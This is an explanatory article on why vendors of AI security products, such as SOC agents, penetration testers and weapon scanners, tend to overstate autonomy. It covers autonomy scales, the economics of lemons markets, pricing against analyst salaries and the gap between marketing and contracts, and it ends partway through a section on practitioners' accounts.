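# How Vendor Incentives Shape Claims of Autonomy in AI Security Products

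## What AI security products do and what "autonomous" can mean

AI security products are software and devices that use artificial intelligence to find, investigate or stop threats to an organization. Some products sort alerts from other security tools, some attack a company's own systems to look for flaws, and some scan visitors at an entrance for weapons. Vendors often market them as "autonomous", which suggests that they work with little or no human help, but the security industry has no agreed definition of the word. Buyers rely on the label when they decide how many people to keep for checking the results, and vendors gain from overstating a product's autonomy.

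### Inside a security operations center

Many of these products go to a security operations center (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. *SOC or not*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such a team as typically having analysts who work through alerts, engineers who look after the tools, managers and sometimes threat intelligence specialists.

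AI security products work from telemetry, which is recorded activity such as logins, file changes and network connections. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on computers and servers, records what happens there, raises alerts, and can block a program or cut a machine off from the network. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources, checks them against rules and raises its own alerts. An alert means only that something looks wrong. Someone then has to triage it, deciding whether it is a real threat, harmless, or in need of investigation. Investigation means gathering evidence, such as who logged in, from where, what they did next and which other machines they reached. Response changes something, for example by isolating a laptop, blocking an address or disabling an account. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue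 Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work.

Security operations centers (SOCs) receive more alerts than they can handle. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 percent of them. Nearly all alerts are noise; Ndichu and colleagues report that in one large SOC, only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. SOCs have automated parts of the work for years, mostly with playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that run when a certain kind of alert arrives. Playbooks work poorly in situations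 they weren't designed for, and vendors of newer AI products promise to handle those situations.

### The product families

An AI SOC agent is software that uses a language model to triage or investigate alerts and may recommend or take a response. *Innovation Insight*, an October 2025 note from the research and advisory firm Gartner, lists 25 representative vendors and many uses, including dismissing false positives (harmless events reported as threats), writing incident summaries and, in some products, sending commands to other systems. Gartner found that some vendors want to automate entire workflows, while others want to assist existing staff. It judged at the time that the agents did not replace human operators.

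A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. AI penetration testers plan the attack, scan the target, try out exploits and write up what worked. XBOW, which its maker has advertised as fully autonomous, is one example.

AI screening products monitor people or places. For instance, a walk-through scanner at a school or stadium flags a visitor who may be carrying a weapon, and a guard then searches the visitor's bag. The scanner works autonomously only until it raises the alarm. However good its sensors are, a guard still has to be there and must search by hand after every alarm, including the false ones.

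### What the word runs together

When a vendor calls any of these products autonomous, a buyer needs to know which tasks the product does, whether it may act without approval, under what conditions this holds, and who does the remaining human work. A product can be highly autonomous in one of these respects and much less so in another.

When a product's autonomy varies by task, no single adjective describes it correctly. An agent might triage every alert by itself but be unable to make changes to any system. Real designs often give an agent different amounts of freedom for different actions. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design for language-model agents in a SOC that lets the agent query EDR tools and pull logs freely. The agent may quarantine a mailbox, which an analyst can easily reverse, once a separate AI component has checked its reasoning. The most serious commands run only after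 an analyst clicks a button.

What an AI system can do is easy to confuse with what it is allowed to do without approval. A sales demonstration shows the first, but how the product works after purchase also depends on the second. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, ranks a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size, how fluently it writes or how many agents work together. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same idea inside ExxonMobil. They assess what an agent is technically able to do, treat that as a ceiling, and then decide separately how much of it the company will allow, given the risk and how easily someone can undo a mistake. Their data-engineering agent rated high on capability, but they deliberately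 held it to a lower level of permission. They expect most applications to run at the lowest three of their five levels.

The reverse case also exists. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can only do arithmetic but runs all day unsupervised. It has a great deal of autonomy but very little power to affect anything. So "autonomous" does not mean "advanced", although advertising tends to use it that way.

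Conditions matter because independence in a narrow setting does not carry over to a wide one. The best example is the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the rules of the final round forbade any human interaction. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code, and the average cost was about $152 a task. These results are strong evidence that some security work can be done autonomously. But the contest had a fixed kind of task and a scoring system, and a bad patch would not have disrupted any customer's service. A SOC agent has to deal with missing logs, unusual business practices and attackers who adapt to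 it, so a vendor's claim of autonomy means little unless the vendor specifies which kinds of alert and which systems it covers.

People do the work that the product does not. If they are the customer's staff, the customer can see that work, but they may instead be the vendor's staff. Many organizations buy managed detection and response, a service in which an outside firm watches their systems, and Gartner reports that such firms are now adding AI SOC capabilities. The customer receives a finished verdict and cannot easily tell whether software or one of the vendor's analysts produced it. This arrangement is fine if the vendor discloses it, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, remarked in IEEE Spectrum's *3 Easy Ways to Evaluate AI Claims* (2019) that companies had been caught claiming AI for tasks that human workers did. If the vendor hides its staff's role, the service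 may slow down just when the buyer needs it, because the vendor's analysts are busy, and more people may see the buyer's data than the buyer supposes.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its short history with the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. The best-known scale today is for cars. It was created by the standards body SAE International and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, a Level 4 car handles most normal driving and pulls over when it meets conditions it cannot manage, while a Level 5 car drives itself in all conditions.

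Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted this scale to security in June 2025. He is a roboticist, and he starts from a distinction that he considers settled in robotics. Automation carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. Autonomy requires a system to perceive its surroundings, reason about uncertainty and adapt its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers never programmed. By this standard a scanner that checks a website against a list of known flaws is automated, and an agent that picks a promising part of the site, writes its own exploit and interprets the outcome is closer to autonomous. His levels, with his own examples, are these ("LLM" stands for large language model):

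| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything by hand | None; impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual tools | Tools execute commands, a person makes every decision | Metasploit, Nmap |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | AI suggests a plan, a person carries it out | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | AI scans, exploits and reports in well-defined cases; a person handles odd cases, validation and fixes | AutoPT, VulnBot |
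| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | AI covers the whole job, including proposed fixes, under human oversight | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does every task in all conditions with no person | None as of June 2025 |

He placed the leading products of that time, including XBOW, at Levels 3 to 4. His employer, Alias Robotics, develops CAI, an open-source tool that competes with the products he criticizes, and CAI is the only example he gives at Level 4. He is also a co-author of PentestGPT. He calls CAI "semi-autonomous" too, but his ratings of rival products are still a competitor's opinion.

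The scale also changes its criterion near the top, where vendors and critics disagree. From Level 2 to Level 4, a product moves up by taking on more tasks: planning, then scanning and exploiting, then mitigation. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same tasks and differ in the range of conditions and in whether there is a supervisor. His definition of autonomy also covers how a product chooses its actions, but not whether anyone must approve them. A ten-year-old playbook that locks accounts at night without supervision is pure automation by his definition, yet it has more authority than a sophisticated agent that must wait for approval. For a buyer, it is more practical to define automation as carrying out a task without a person doing each step, whether or not a person must approve the result, and autonomy as the extent to which a product chooses and carries out actions without a person's prior approval,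 under stated conditions.

Mayoral-Vilches also proposes a rule for judging sales claims. If a person can veto the product at any point, or reviews its actions afterward, that person is part of the decision and the product is not Level 5. The rule is sound for approval gates, where a product must wait for a person before it acts. The claim that such a product "requires no human input" is false, and the buyer has to pay someone to give the approvals.

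As a general test of autonomy, however, this rule is too broad. A Level 5 car with a stop button for passengers is still Level 5, because that level depends on where and when the car can drive. Feng and colleagues give the user an emergency off-switch at their highest level and still describe the agent as fully autonomous. The rule also ignores why approval is required. A hospital that insists on approving every account lockout is limiting what the product may do, which does not show what it could do alone. The absence of a human veto does not make a product fully autonomous either. The DARPA contest systems ran without one and were still nowhere near able to operate in "all conditions". *Alex Roy's Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy*, from around the start of 2020, applies a narrower rule to cars that works better: a vehicle that *requires* human supervision is not autonomous.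 In a security product, the person is a safeguard if the product carries on when nobody answers, and a necessary part of its operation if it stops.

Mohsin and colleagues built a scale for SOCs in particular, also on the SAE model, with five levels. At Level 0 analysts do everything. At Level 1 the AI recommends and a person decides, at Level 2 it prepares an action and waits for approval, at Level 3 it acts and brings in people only for exceptions, and at Level 4 people set policy and audit. This is closer to what a buyer needs than Mayoral-Vilches's list, since each step up removes a human decision. Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for autonomy A, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

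A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk, T the analysts' trust in the system, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If both weights are 0.5, complexity is 0.4, risk is 0.8 and trust is 0.5, the result is 0.7, which falls in their Level 3. Raising trust to 0.9 gives 0.94, which is Level 4, although neither the task nor its risk has changed. At full trust, risk drops out of the formula. The formula is best read as a rule for how much autonomy a SOC should grant, and it is only as reliable as the estimate of trust used in it. Mohsin and colleagues want that estimate to rest on explainability, past performance and low uncertainty, but an impressive label could also raise it. They define human involvement as 1 − A, which does not distinguish between involvement by the customer and by the vendor.

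### One stolen account

Suppose an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. from a country where the employee has never worked, then sets up a rule that forwards mail to an outside address. A security product links these events and infers that someone has stolen the password. It might now (a) recommend that an analyst disable the account, (b) disable the account after the analyst approves, or (c) disable the account at once and report it afterwards. The vendor could advertise "autonomous defense against account takeover" in all three cases without lying outright, because the software detected, investigated and identified the attack on its own each time.

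Level numbers do not clear this up unless the vendor says whose scale it is using. Disabling after a click is Level 2 on Mohsin and colleagues' scale, the third of five levels on Zheng and colleagues' scale, and at most Level 3 on Mayoral-Vilches's. Feng and colleagues call a user who only signs off on consequential actions an "approver", which is their Level 4. Zheng and colleagues' third level can also include option (c), since it allows unapproved actions that someone can reverse.

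The differences show up when the product is wrong, which will happen often because real attacks are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 account alerts in a day and one is a true attack, the 0.01 percent that Ndichu and colleagues report. If the product catches that attack and misjudges only 1 percent of the harmless alerts, it will still flag about 100 innocent accounts. Under (a), an analyst has 101 recommendations to read and may well reach the important one after the intruder has finished. Under (b), someone must approve or refuse 101 actions, so the buyer needs staff on duty overnight with the evidence on screen and enough time to refuse. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may drift into rubber-stamping, and labeling a product "autonomous" does little to discourage that. Under (c), the product acts on all 101 accounts, and about 100 legitimate users cannot log in.

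Option (c) can still be reasonable, because an intruder can do a lot of damage in the twenty minutes an analyst takes to answer, and someone can switch a disabled account back on. Ghanem proposes to decide such cases by consequence, reversibility, time pressure, ease of verification, and exposure to adversaries. Locking an intern's account scores well on most of these criteria, but locking the payroll account or an on-call surgeon's account does not. An attacker who learns what triggers the lockout can also use it to shut out the defenders. In Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*, threat detection engineer Chase Theodos names account disablement among the actions that vendors promote too early, arguing that AI struggles to tell malicious behavior from legitimate but unusual behavior. A buyer who chooses (c) needs a list of exempt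 accounts, a quick way to restore access, someone reachable by phone, and a regular count of wrongful lockouts, almost none of which is necessary under (a).

The product also dismissed some 9,900 alerts as harmless. Closing an alert is an action, so if nobody approves the closures, a product that "only recommends" is acting on its own. It is easy to forget that someone always needs to go back and sample the dismissed alerts, which is the only way to find an attack among them.

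### AI washing, agent washing and autonomy-washing

Critics have modeled several terms for overstatement about AI on "greenwashing", the exaggeration of a product's environmental merits. The broadest, "AI washing", means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or exaggerating how well it does. Gartner (2017) used the term before the AI Now Institute at New York University, which is often credited with coining it in 2019. Gartner applied it to companies that used the AI label "a little too indiscriminately", at a time when more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or claimed to use AI.

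Agent washing means relabeling chatbots or scripted automation as AI agents. Gartner (2025) used the term in June 2025 for the rebranding of such products "without substantial agentic capabilities", and trade press such as ITPro credits the firm with coining it. In the same announcement, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. This widely quoted figure deserves some caution because it covers all agentic AI, not just security, and the announcement neither lists the 130 vendors nor explains how Gartner counted them. ITPro also reported the figure as 130 products rather than vendors. *Agent Washing* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, extends the term to companies that overstate how autonomous or reliable a genuine agent is.

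That wider sense overlaps with autonomy-washing, which means presenting a product as needing less human involvement than it does. The idea comes from cars. Liza Dixon, a doctoral candidate who studied how people interact with automation, coined "autonowashing" in reply to a tweet by Roy, according to Autonocast's *Liza Dixon on Autonowashing and More*. Roy's glossary credited Dixon with the word before Dixon (2020), in *Autonowashing*, gave it an academic definition. That definition, which O'Toole (2021), in *Word*, quoted on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, covers claims that "misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision required" by a product, service or technology, so it also applies to security software. Dixon adds that people can do it unknowingly, by repeating someone else's mistaken account of what a system can do. A reseller or a buyer's IT department, for example,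 may well pass on a vendor's exaggeration in good faith.

These faults can occur separately. Selling a fixed account-locking script as an "AI agent" is agent washing, even though the script runs without approval. If a vendor claims that its language-model agent works alone, without telling customers that analysts on shift correct its verdicts, that is autonomy-washing, even though the product is a capable AI agent.

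## Why vendors gain from claiming more autonomy

An exaggerated claim benefits a vendor only if buyers have trouble checking it, and security products are unusually hard to check. A company that installs one and then has a quiet year can't tell from that whether the product protected it, nobody attacked, or an intruder got in unnoticed.

### What a quiet year tells the buyer

An example with invented numbers shows how little a buyer learns from experience. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of a serious attack in any year, and a good product stops 90 percent of such attacks while a poor one stops 50 percent. The chance of a year without a breach is then 99.5 percent with the good product and 97.5 percent with the poor one. A buyer who initially thinks the two equally likely should be 50.5 percent confident of owning the good one after one year without a breach, and only about 55 percent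 confident after ten such years.

Woods and Simpson, in *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, give the same reason for the difficulty, which is that losses are partly random and so are weak evidence of a product's quality. Testing is also of limited help. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compares a gate with a burglar alarm. Anyone can kick a gate to see if it holds, but the owner of an alarm can check only that it arms and beeps, not that it prevents burglaries. The owner could hire a burglar to test it, but that burglar may be incompetent or lie about the result, and a real one will look for whatever gap the test missed. Companies seem not to know how well their own defenses work. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) reports a survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from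 the research firm Forrester. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely.

Autonomy is somewhat easier for a buyer to observe than protection, because the buyer can count the hours its staff spend on a product. But those hours do not show whether it was safe for staff to stop checking the product's decisions. An agent saves as much staff time by dismissing a real attack as by dismissing a false alarm. The buyer sees the saving the same day but may not discover the break-in until months later, if ever.

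### The market for lemons

Economists have a standard model for markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) built it around used cars, and *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applied it to security products. In Anderson's example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones, the lemons, are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks both kinds equally likely will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

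Akerlof's own version is bleaker, because no cars sell at any price. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so a sale at any price in between would leave both better off. But at a price p of up to 2, owners offer only cars they value at p or less. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so a buyer values the average one at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

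In *A Security Market for Lemons*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) gave the example of Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker advertised that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at Tweakers.net found no self-destruct function and no encryption, and they could easily bypass the password. Schneier wrote that he could not tell a rival encrypted stick from Secustick by its description, because makers named the same algorithms and made the same claims. Good security takes longer to design and test, so weaker products reach the market sooner, cost less and have more features.

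Buyers who cannot judge quality compare products by what they can count. Schneier mentions reviews that compared firewalls by packets per second and intrusion detection systems by their number of attack signatures. AI SOC agents now have a similar figure, the share of alerts they handle without a person. Dropzone AI, which sells such an agent, advertises that customers clear 90 percent of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. *SACR AI SOC Market Landscape For 2025* (Odum and Kitab, 2025) repeats a figure of more than 95 percent for a competitor, Crogl. A vendor can raise this share by setting the product to dismiss more alerts, so it means little without a count of the attacks among the dismissed alerts.

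The owner of a good used car keeps it when the price is too low, but a software vendor can go on selling because, as Anderson notes, further copies cost very little to produce. The low price instead removes the vendor's reason to spend money on improving the product. Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, objected that buyers are uncertain about used cars because each one is unique, whereas security products are not. If every customer gets the same product, one customer's experience should help the next. This objection is reasonable for a firewall that stays the same for years, but weaker for an AI agent, because the vendor may change the underlying model at any time and the results depend on each customer's logs and working habits.

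Grigg objects that sellers do not know how good their products are either, so neither side can choose rationally and everyone herds toward whatever the industry currently regards as best practice. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. He is probably right about protection much of the time, since a vendor also learns little about attacks that its product missed. But he is probably wrong about autonomy, because a vendor knows how many analysts it has on shift, how often they overturn the software's verdicts, and often which automatic actions its customers have switched off. The lemons model therefore fits claims about autonomy better than claims about protection.

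The person who chooses a product may not want to know whether it is as autonomous as the vendor claims. Anderson observes that quality suffers further when the people who evaluate a product don't bear the consequences of its failure, and that managers knowingly buy second-rate products from big suppliers because this is the safest choice for their careers. A security chief who has promised the board to hold down hiring has a similar reason not to look too closely at a product that is supposed to make this possible.

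### Selling against a salary

Vendors have more to gain from exaggerating autonomy than accuracy or speed, because a claim of autonomy lets them compare their price with an analyst's pay, which is far higher than the price of most tools. *Services*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in March 2026, presents the investor's version of this argument. According to the essay, companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, so a firm that sells finished work (an "autopilot") competes for six times as much spending as one that sells a tool (a "copilot"). The essay lists alert triage among the tasks ready to be sold as finished work.

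Dropzone AI compares the price of its AI analyst with the salaries of human analysts. It puts an analyst's average salary in the United States at $134,000 and assumes that an analyst can investigate about 4,000 alerts a year, at 25 minutes each. A company with 8,000 more alerts could hire two analysts for $268,000, or buy one AI analyst "at roughly 1/10th of the cost", which would be about $27,000. The AI analyst delivers a report that is "ready for review", but Dropzone's comparison leaves out the cost of that review. If a person spends 5 minutes on each report, 8,000 reports take 667 hours, or 40 percent of an analyst's investigating time for the year. That adds about $54,000, which brings the AI option to 30 percent of the two salaries instead of 10. At 15 minutes a report, it costs 70 percent. Most of the saving therefore depends on how little the buyer checks the reports, and a claim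 of autonomy implies that little checking is needed.

Other vendors price or describe their products in units of staff. Securonix (2026) sells an "AI SOC Analyst" called Sam at a list price of $15,000 a year for 250 hours of work a month, or about $5 an hour. Securonix deducts hours from this allowance as the agents work and shows customers both the time saved and the time billed. A buyer should ask whether the time saved is net of the time human analysts spend checking the agents' work. Darktrace advertises "the equivalent of 30 extra analysts" on its *Cyber AI Analyst* page. At Dropzone's salary figure, 30 analysts would cost $4 million a year, which makes almost any software price look small.

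The comparison is most persuasive to buyers who cannot hire. Darktrace cites its 30 analysts alongside an estimated global shortage of 4 million cybersecurity workers in 2023, and Dropzone says in its funding announcement that 67 percent of organizations face critical staffing shortages. The shortage is a real reason to buy such products, but it also means that the buyers who most want them have the fewest staff available to test them.

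### Categories and investors

Claiming autonomy also places a firm in a new product category. Odum and Kitab describe a surge of vendors entering or "pivoting into" the AI SOC market within 12 to 15 months, which made it hard for security leaders to distinguish marketing from capability. One product they cover, D3 Security's Morpheus, is labeled "Autonomous SOC" and includes features from D3's earlier years selling playbook automation. A firm can add real AI to an old product, so this need not be agent washing. But when rivals call themselves autonomous, a vendor that offers "faster playbooks" may never get onto a buyer's shortlist, even if its product does the same work. Odum and Kitab compiled their comparison from vendors' questionnaire answers and demonstrations, with 13 vendors taking part as partners, so it partly reflects the vendors' own claims.

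Investors look for the same label. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports figures from the investment firm DataTribe for American startups in the third quarter of 2026. The largest group, with over a third of the cybersecurity deals at the seed stage (a startup's first substantial funding), was AI security, but most of those companies protect other firms' AI agents. AI for security operations tied for second place, driven by startups whose models and data platforms are meant to run such operations autonomously. Larger rounds in 2026 include these:

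| Company | What it sells | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenex | AI defense against cyberattacks | $250 million (March) | Over $1 billion |
| Exaforce | AI SOC agents and a managed service | $125 million (May) | $725 million, reported |
| RunSybil | "Autonomous" penetration testing | $40 million (March) | Undisclosed |

The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026), SiliconANGLE's *Agentic SOC startup Exaforce closes $125M round at reported $725M valuation* (2026) and Fortune (2026). Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Financing Surges 33% Year-Over-Year to $3.8B in Q1 2026* (2026) gives total financing for the whole cybersecurity industry. Momentum is an investment bank that specializes in cybersecurity, so it benefits from an active market.

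These sums show what investors want, but not that anyone exaggerated to get them. The evidence for that link is mainly testimony. In SC Media's *What is 'AI washing?'*, from 2024, Ben Bernstein, a security company's chief executive and former venture partner, said that investor pressure was likely driving companies to exaggerate. Rising revenue expectations make this plausible. According to Zorz, the annual recurring revenue a startup is expected to have before its Series A, the next major funding round, has risen from about $1 million a few years ago to about $3 million for a strong round, while the number of such rounds has stayed roughly flat since early 2025. A founder who must reach the higher figure before the money runs out will care more about this quarter's sales than about renewals in two years.

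A vendor that combines software with a service, as Exaforce does, also has a reason to overstate the software's share of the work to investors, even if its customers are happy with the service. Investors care a great deal about that share because a firm that needs more analysts for each new customer grows more slowly and earns less on each sale than one whose software does the work.

### When overclaiming pays

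A simple rule brings these pressures together. Let g be the extra profit per deal from the exaggerated description, compared with an honest one. Let v be the chance that the buyer finds out, L the vendor's loss if so, q the chance of a legal penalty and F its size. Overclaiming pays when

g(1 − v) > vL + qF

The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates: g = $100,000, L = $200,000, q = 1 percent and F = $1 million. If v is 20 percent, the expected gain is $80,000 and the expected cost is $40,000 + $10,000 = $50,000, so exaggeration is profitable. If v is 40 percent, the expected gain falls to $60,000 and the expected cost rises to $90,000, so exaggeration loses money. The break-even point is v = (g − qF)/(g + L), which is 30 percent here.

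A vendor who is found out often keeps the gain, contrary to the rule's assumption, because a customer who discovers the truth in month six may already have paid for the full year. If the vendor keeps g either way, exaggeration is profitable up to v = 45 percent. Damage to the vendor's reputation lowers the break-even point. If each disappointed customer warns off two others, whose deals would have brought in $100,000 each, L doubles to $400,000 and the break-even point under the original rule falls to 18 percent.

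Penalties matter less than their size suggests. A regulator usually acts against an advertising claim, and a vendor may have used the same claim in a hundred deals. If the 1 percent chance of a $1 million fine applies to all hundred deals rather than to each one, the expected penalty is $100 per deal instead of $10,000, and the break-even point rises from 30 to 33 percent. On these numbers, raising the chance that buyers find out deters vendors much more than a rare fine does.

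That chance depends partly on the claim itself. A buyer who believes a product needs no checking will check it less and so find fewer of its mistakes. A vendor can lower v further by having its own staff quietly correct the verdicts, at least until it has more customers than its staff can cover. Small exaggerations are also harder to detect than large ones, so the rule favors a stretched truth over a fabrication like Secustick.

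### Reasons to claim less

Vendors also have reasons for restraint. In a comment under Schneier's essay, John Neystadt objected that, unlike the seller of a used car, who makes one sale, a software company has a reputation to protect because it wants its customers to buy the next version. Most AI SOC agents are sold by subscription, so his objection has some force. Wayne Schepens, who runs a communications firm for the industry, told SC Media that it is "pretty good at self-policing", because investors investigate, buyers demand trials and industry analysts scrutinize products. Yet a year later Odum and Kitab still found buyers struggling to separate claims from capability. Switching costs also weaken the threat not to renew. Anderson explains that customers who have invested in a supplier's technology become locked in. A SOC that has connected an agent to dozens of systems and rewritten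 its procedures around it may tolerate a lot of disappointment before replacing it.

Liability is a stronger restraint. If an agent disables the wrong account on its own, the error looks like the vendor's, but if an analyst approved the step, it looks like the analyst's. Anderson shows why liability matters with the example of cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. A vendor that leaves responsibility for its agent's mistakes with the customer likewise has less reason to prevent them.

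Sequoia's essay notes that the professional who uses a copilot takes responsibility for its output. A vendor that sells an autopilot, which delivers finished work, earns more but loses that protection. Vendors therefore gain most when they can charge autopilot prices while the user remains responsible for the output.

Mayoral-Vilches writes that his team found some language model providers playing down their models' abilities in security work. He does not give a motive, but a provider might well fear that a reputation for skill at hacking would bring restrictions. Vendors who sell to analysts, or to firms that employ them, also have a commercial reason to make modest claims. Sequoia warns in its essay that a copilot company that starts selling the work takes that work away from its own customers. Understatement also costs buyers money if they pay people to repeat checks that the product no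 longer needs.

### The advertisement and the small print

A vendor that wants both a high price and low liability can say different things in different documents. Securonix is a mild and quite open example. It sells an "AI SOC Analyst", priced per analyst, and describes its platform as "built to decide and act" across the life of a threat, "with a human-in-the-loop philosophy". The launch announcement adds that human analysts "remain in control" and that Securonix measures the product by "analyst work completed". These statements can all be true if the agent does routine work alone and waits for approval of anything serious. But a buyer cannot learn from them which actions need approval, or how many people must be on duty to give it.

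In its guide to cost savings, Dropzone similarly promises to automate investigations "end-to-end" and gather evidence "without analysts needing to do anything", but the product then hands over its report for review. Odum and Kitab add that customers can choose to let the product close some alerts automatically, and that Dropzone's own team of experienced analysts regularly samples the AI's decisions and corrects them. This sampling is good practice, but it is human work that a buyer would not infer from the word "autonomous".

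A vendor's contract can widen the gap between its sales claims and what it is bound to deliver. Suppose a vendor advertises "autonomous response", but its manual tells customers to have a qualified person review every proposed action, and its contract makes the customer responsible for whatever the agent does under the customer's account. The contract also has a clause, common in commercial software agreements, under which the written terms replace anything the vendor said earlier. If the agent then shuts down the payroll server, the vendor will point out that nobody carried out the review. A buyer who cut its night shift because of the advertisement would have broken the vendor's instructions. Grigg wrote in 2008 that contracts and disclaimers seemed designed to cancel the promises in security marketing.

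### Exaggeration without deceit

This can all happen without anyone lying, because a marketing department and a customer can each use the word "autonomous" sincerely and mean different things, as the example of the stolen account showed.

Products also change quickly, so a vendor may describe the version it expects to release next month. If the release goes well, the claim becomes true, but until then customers are using the earlier version. Anderson calls the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in markets that reward whoever arrives first.

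Vendors also overstate autonomy out of optimism, which the market rewards. Suppose ten vendors sell agents that can each safely handle 60 percent of a company's alerts without a person. Each vendor makes an honest estimate from different trial customers, and the estimates range from 50 to 70 percent. The company buys from the vendor that promised 70. It plans staffing for the remaining 30 percent of alerts but has to handle 40 percent, a third more than it expected, although no one deceived it. Founders who overrate their products will also tend to raise money more easily than those who see every flaw.

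It is harder to believe that a vendor overstated its agent's autonomy in good faith if it knew how often the agent was wrong. A firm that pays analysts to correct its agent's verdicts knows roughly how often that happens. A clause requiring human review is weaker evidence that the vendor knew, since lawyers may add one as a precaution even when the product rarely needs review.

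## What is claimed and what is deployed in security operations centers

Most buyers first learn about an AI security agent from its vendor's advertising. Practitioners' accounts, surveys and tests show how closely that advertising matches practice, but many of these also come from companies that sell AI security products.

### What vendors advertise

Large security companies now use the language of autonomy to describe response as well as analysis. Darktrace's *The AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity*, a framework for rating companies' progress with AI, describes "full alert analysis handled autonomously by AI systems" and containment "at machine speed". Palo Alto Networks' *Best AI SOC Tools* says the work of AI SOC agents extends to "containment orchestration". Elastic's *Why AI won't steal your SOC analyst job* says AI "will run complex incident response playbooks with minimal human intervention",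 and Splunk's *Security Predictions 2026* predicts that analysts will be "stewards of autonomous decision-making". In an article contributed to The Hacker News (2026), the startup Conifers promotes an "end-to-end agentic SOC" and adds that customers "set the scope and authority each agent operates under".

The table sorts these passages by the four things a buyer needs to know about autonomy. A vendor's manual may fill some of the gaps.

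| Vendor | Tasks | Action without approval | Conditions | Remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Alert analysis, containment | Implied by "machine speed" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Palo Alto Networks | Checking threat intelligence and context, coordinating containment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elastic | Running response playbooks across several tools | Implied by "minimal" intervention | Not stated | Customer's analysts oversee the response |
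| Splunk | Repetitive work | Implied; analysts decide when to step in | Low risk | Customer's analysts tune policies and make the hard judgments |
| Conifers | Everything from threat intelligence to remediation | As far as the customer allows | Whatever the customer sets | Customer's staff supervise |

All five vendors name tasks, but only Splunk and Conifers mention any conditions, and Conifers lets the customer write them. This is sensible design, but it makes Conifers' claim almost impossible to disprove. Even if a customer never trusts the product enough to turn on automatic response, it is still as autonomous as the customer allows. The passages from Elastic and Splunk are predictions, so a buyer cannot hold either company to them today.

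Some marketing is more modest. Darktrace warns on the same page that "error-prone" generative AI requires close human oversight. *Hype Check* (Barros, 2026), a post for the startup Prophet Security, presents AI as a way to multiply what analysts can do, not to replace them. Vendors can also use skepticism to sell. Prophet Security, which sells an AI SOC agent, describes the market as "full of claims that haven't been tested in production" in *Most AI SOC Agents Won't Deliver on Their Promises*, and offers buyers a Gartner report with questions to ask.

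### What practitioners described

In a 2026 study, Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI, compared vendors' claims with practice. According to Help Net Security, they drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, practitioners' public comments on Reddit and Discord, and interviews with security chiefs and detection engineers who run AI SOC tools in production.

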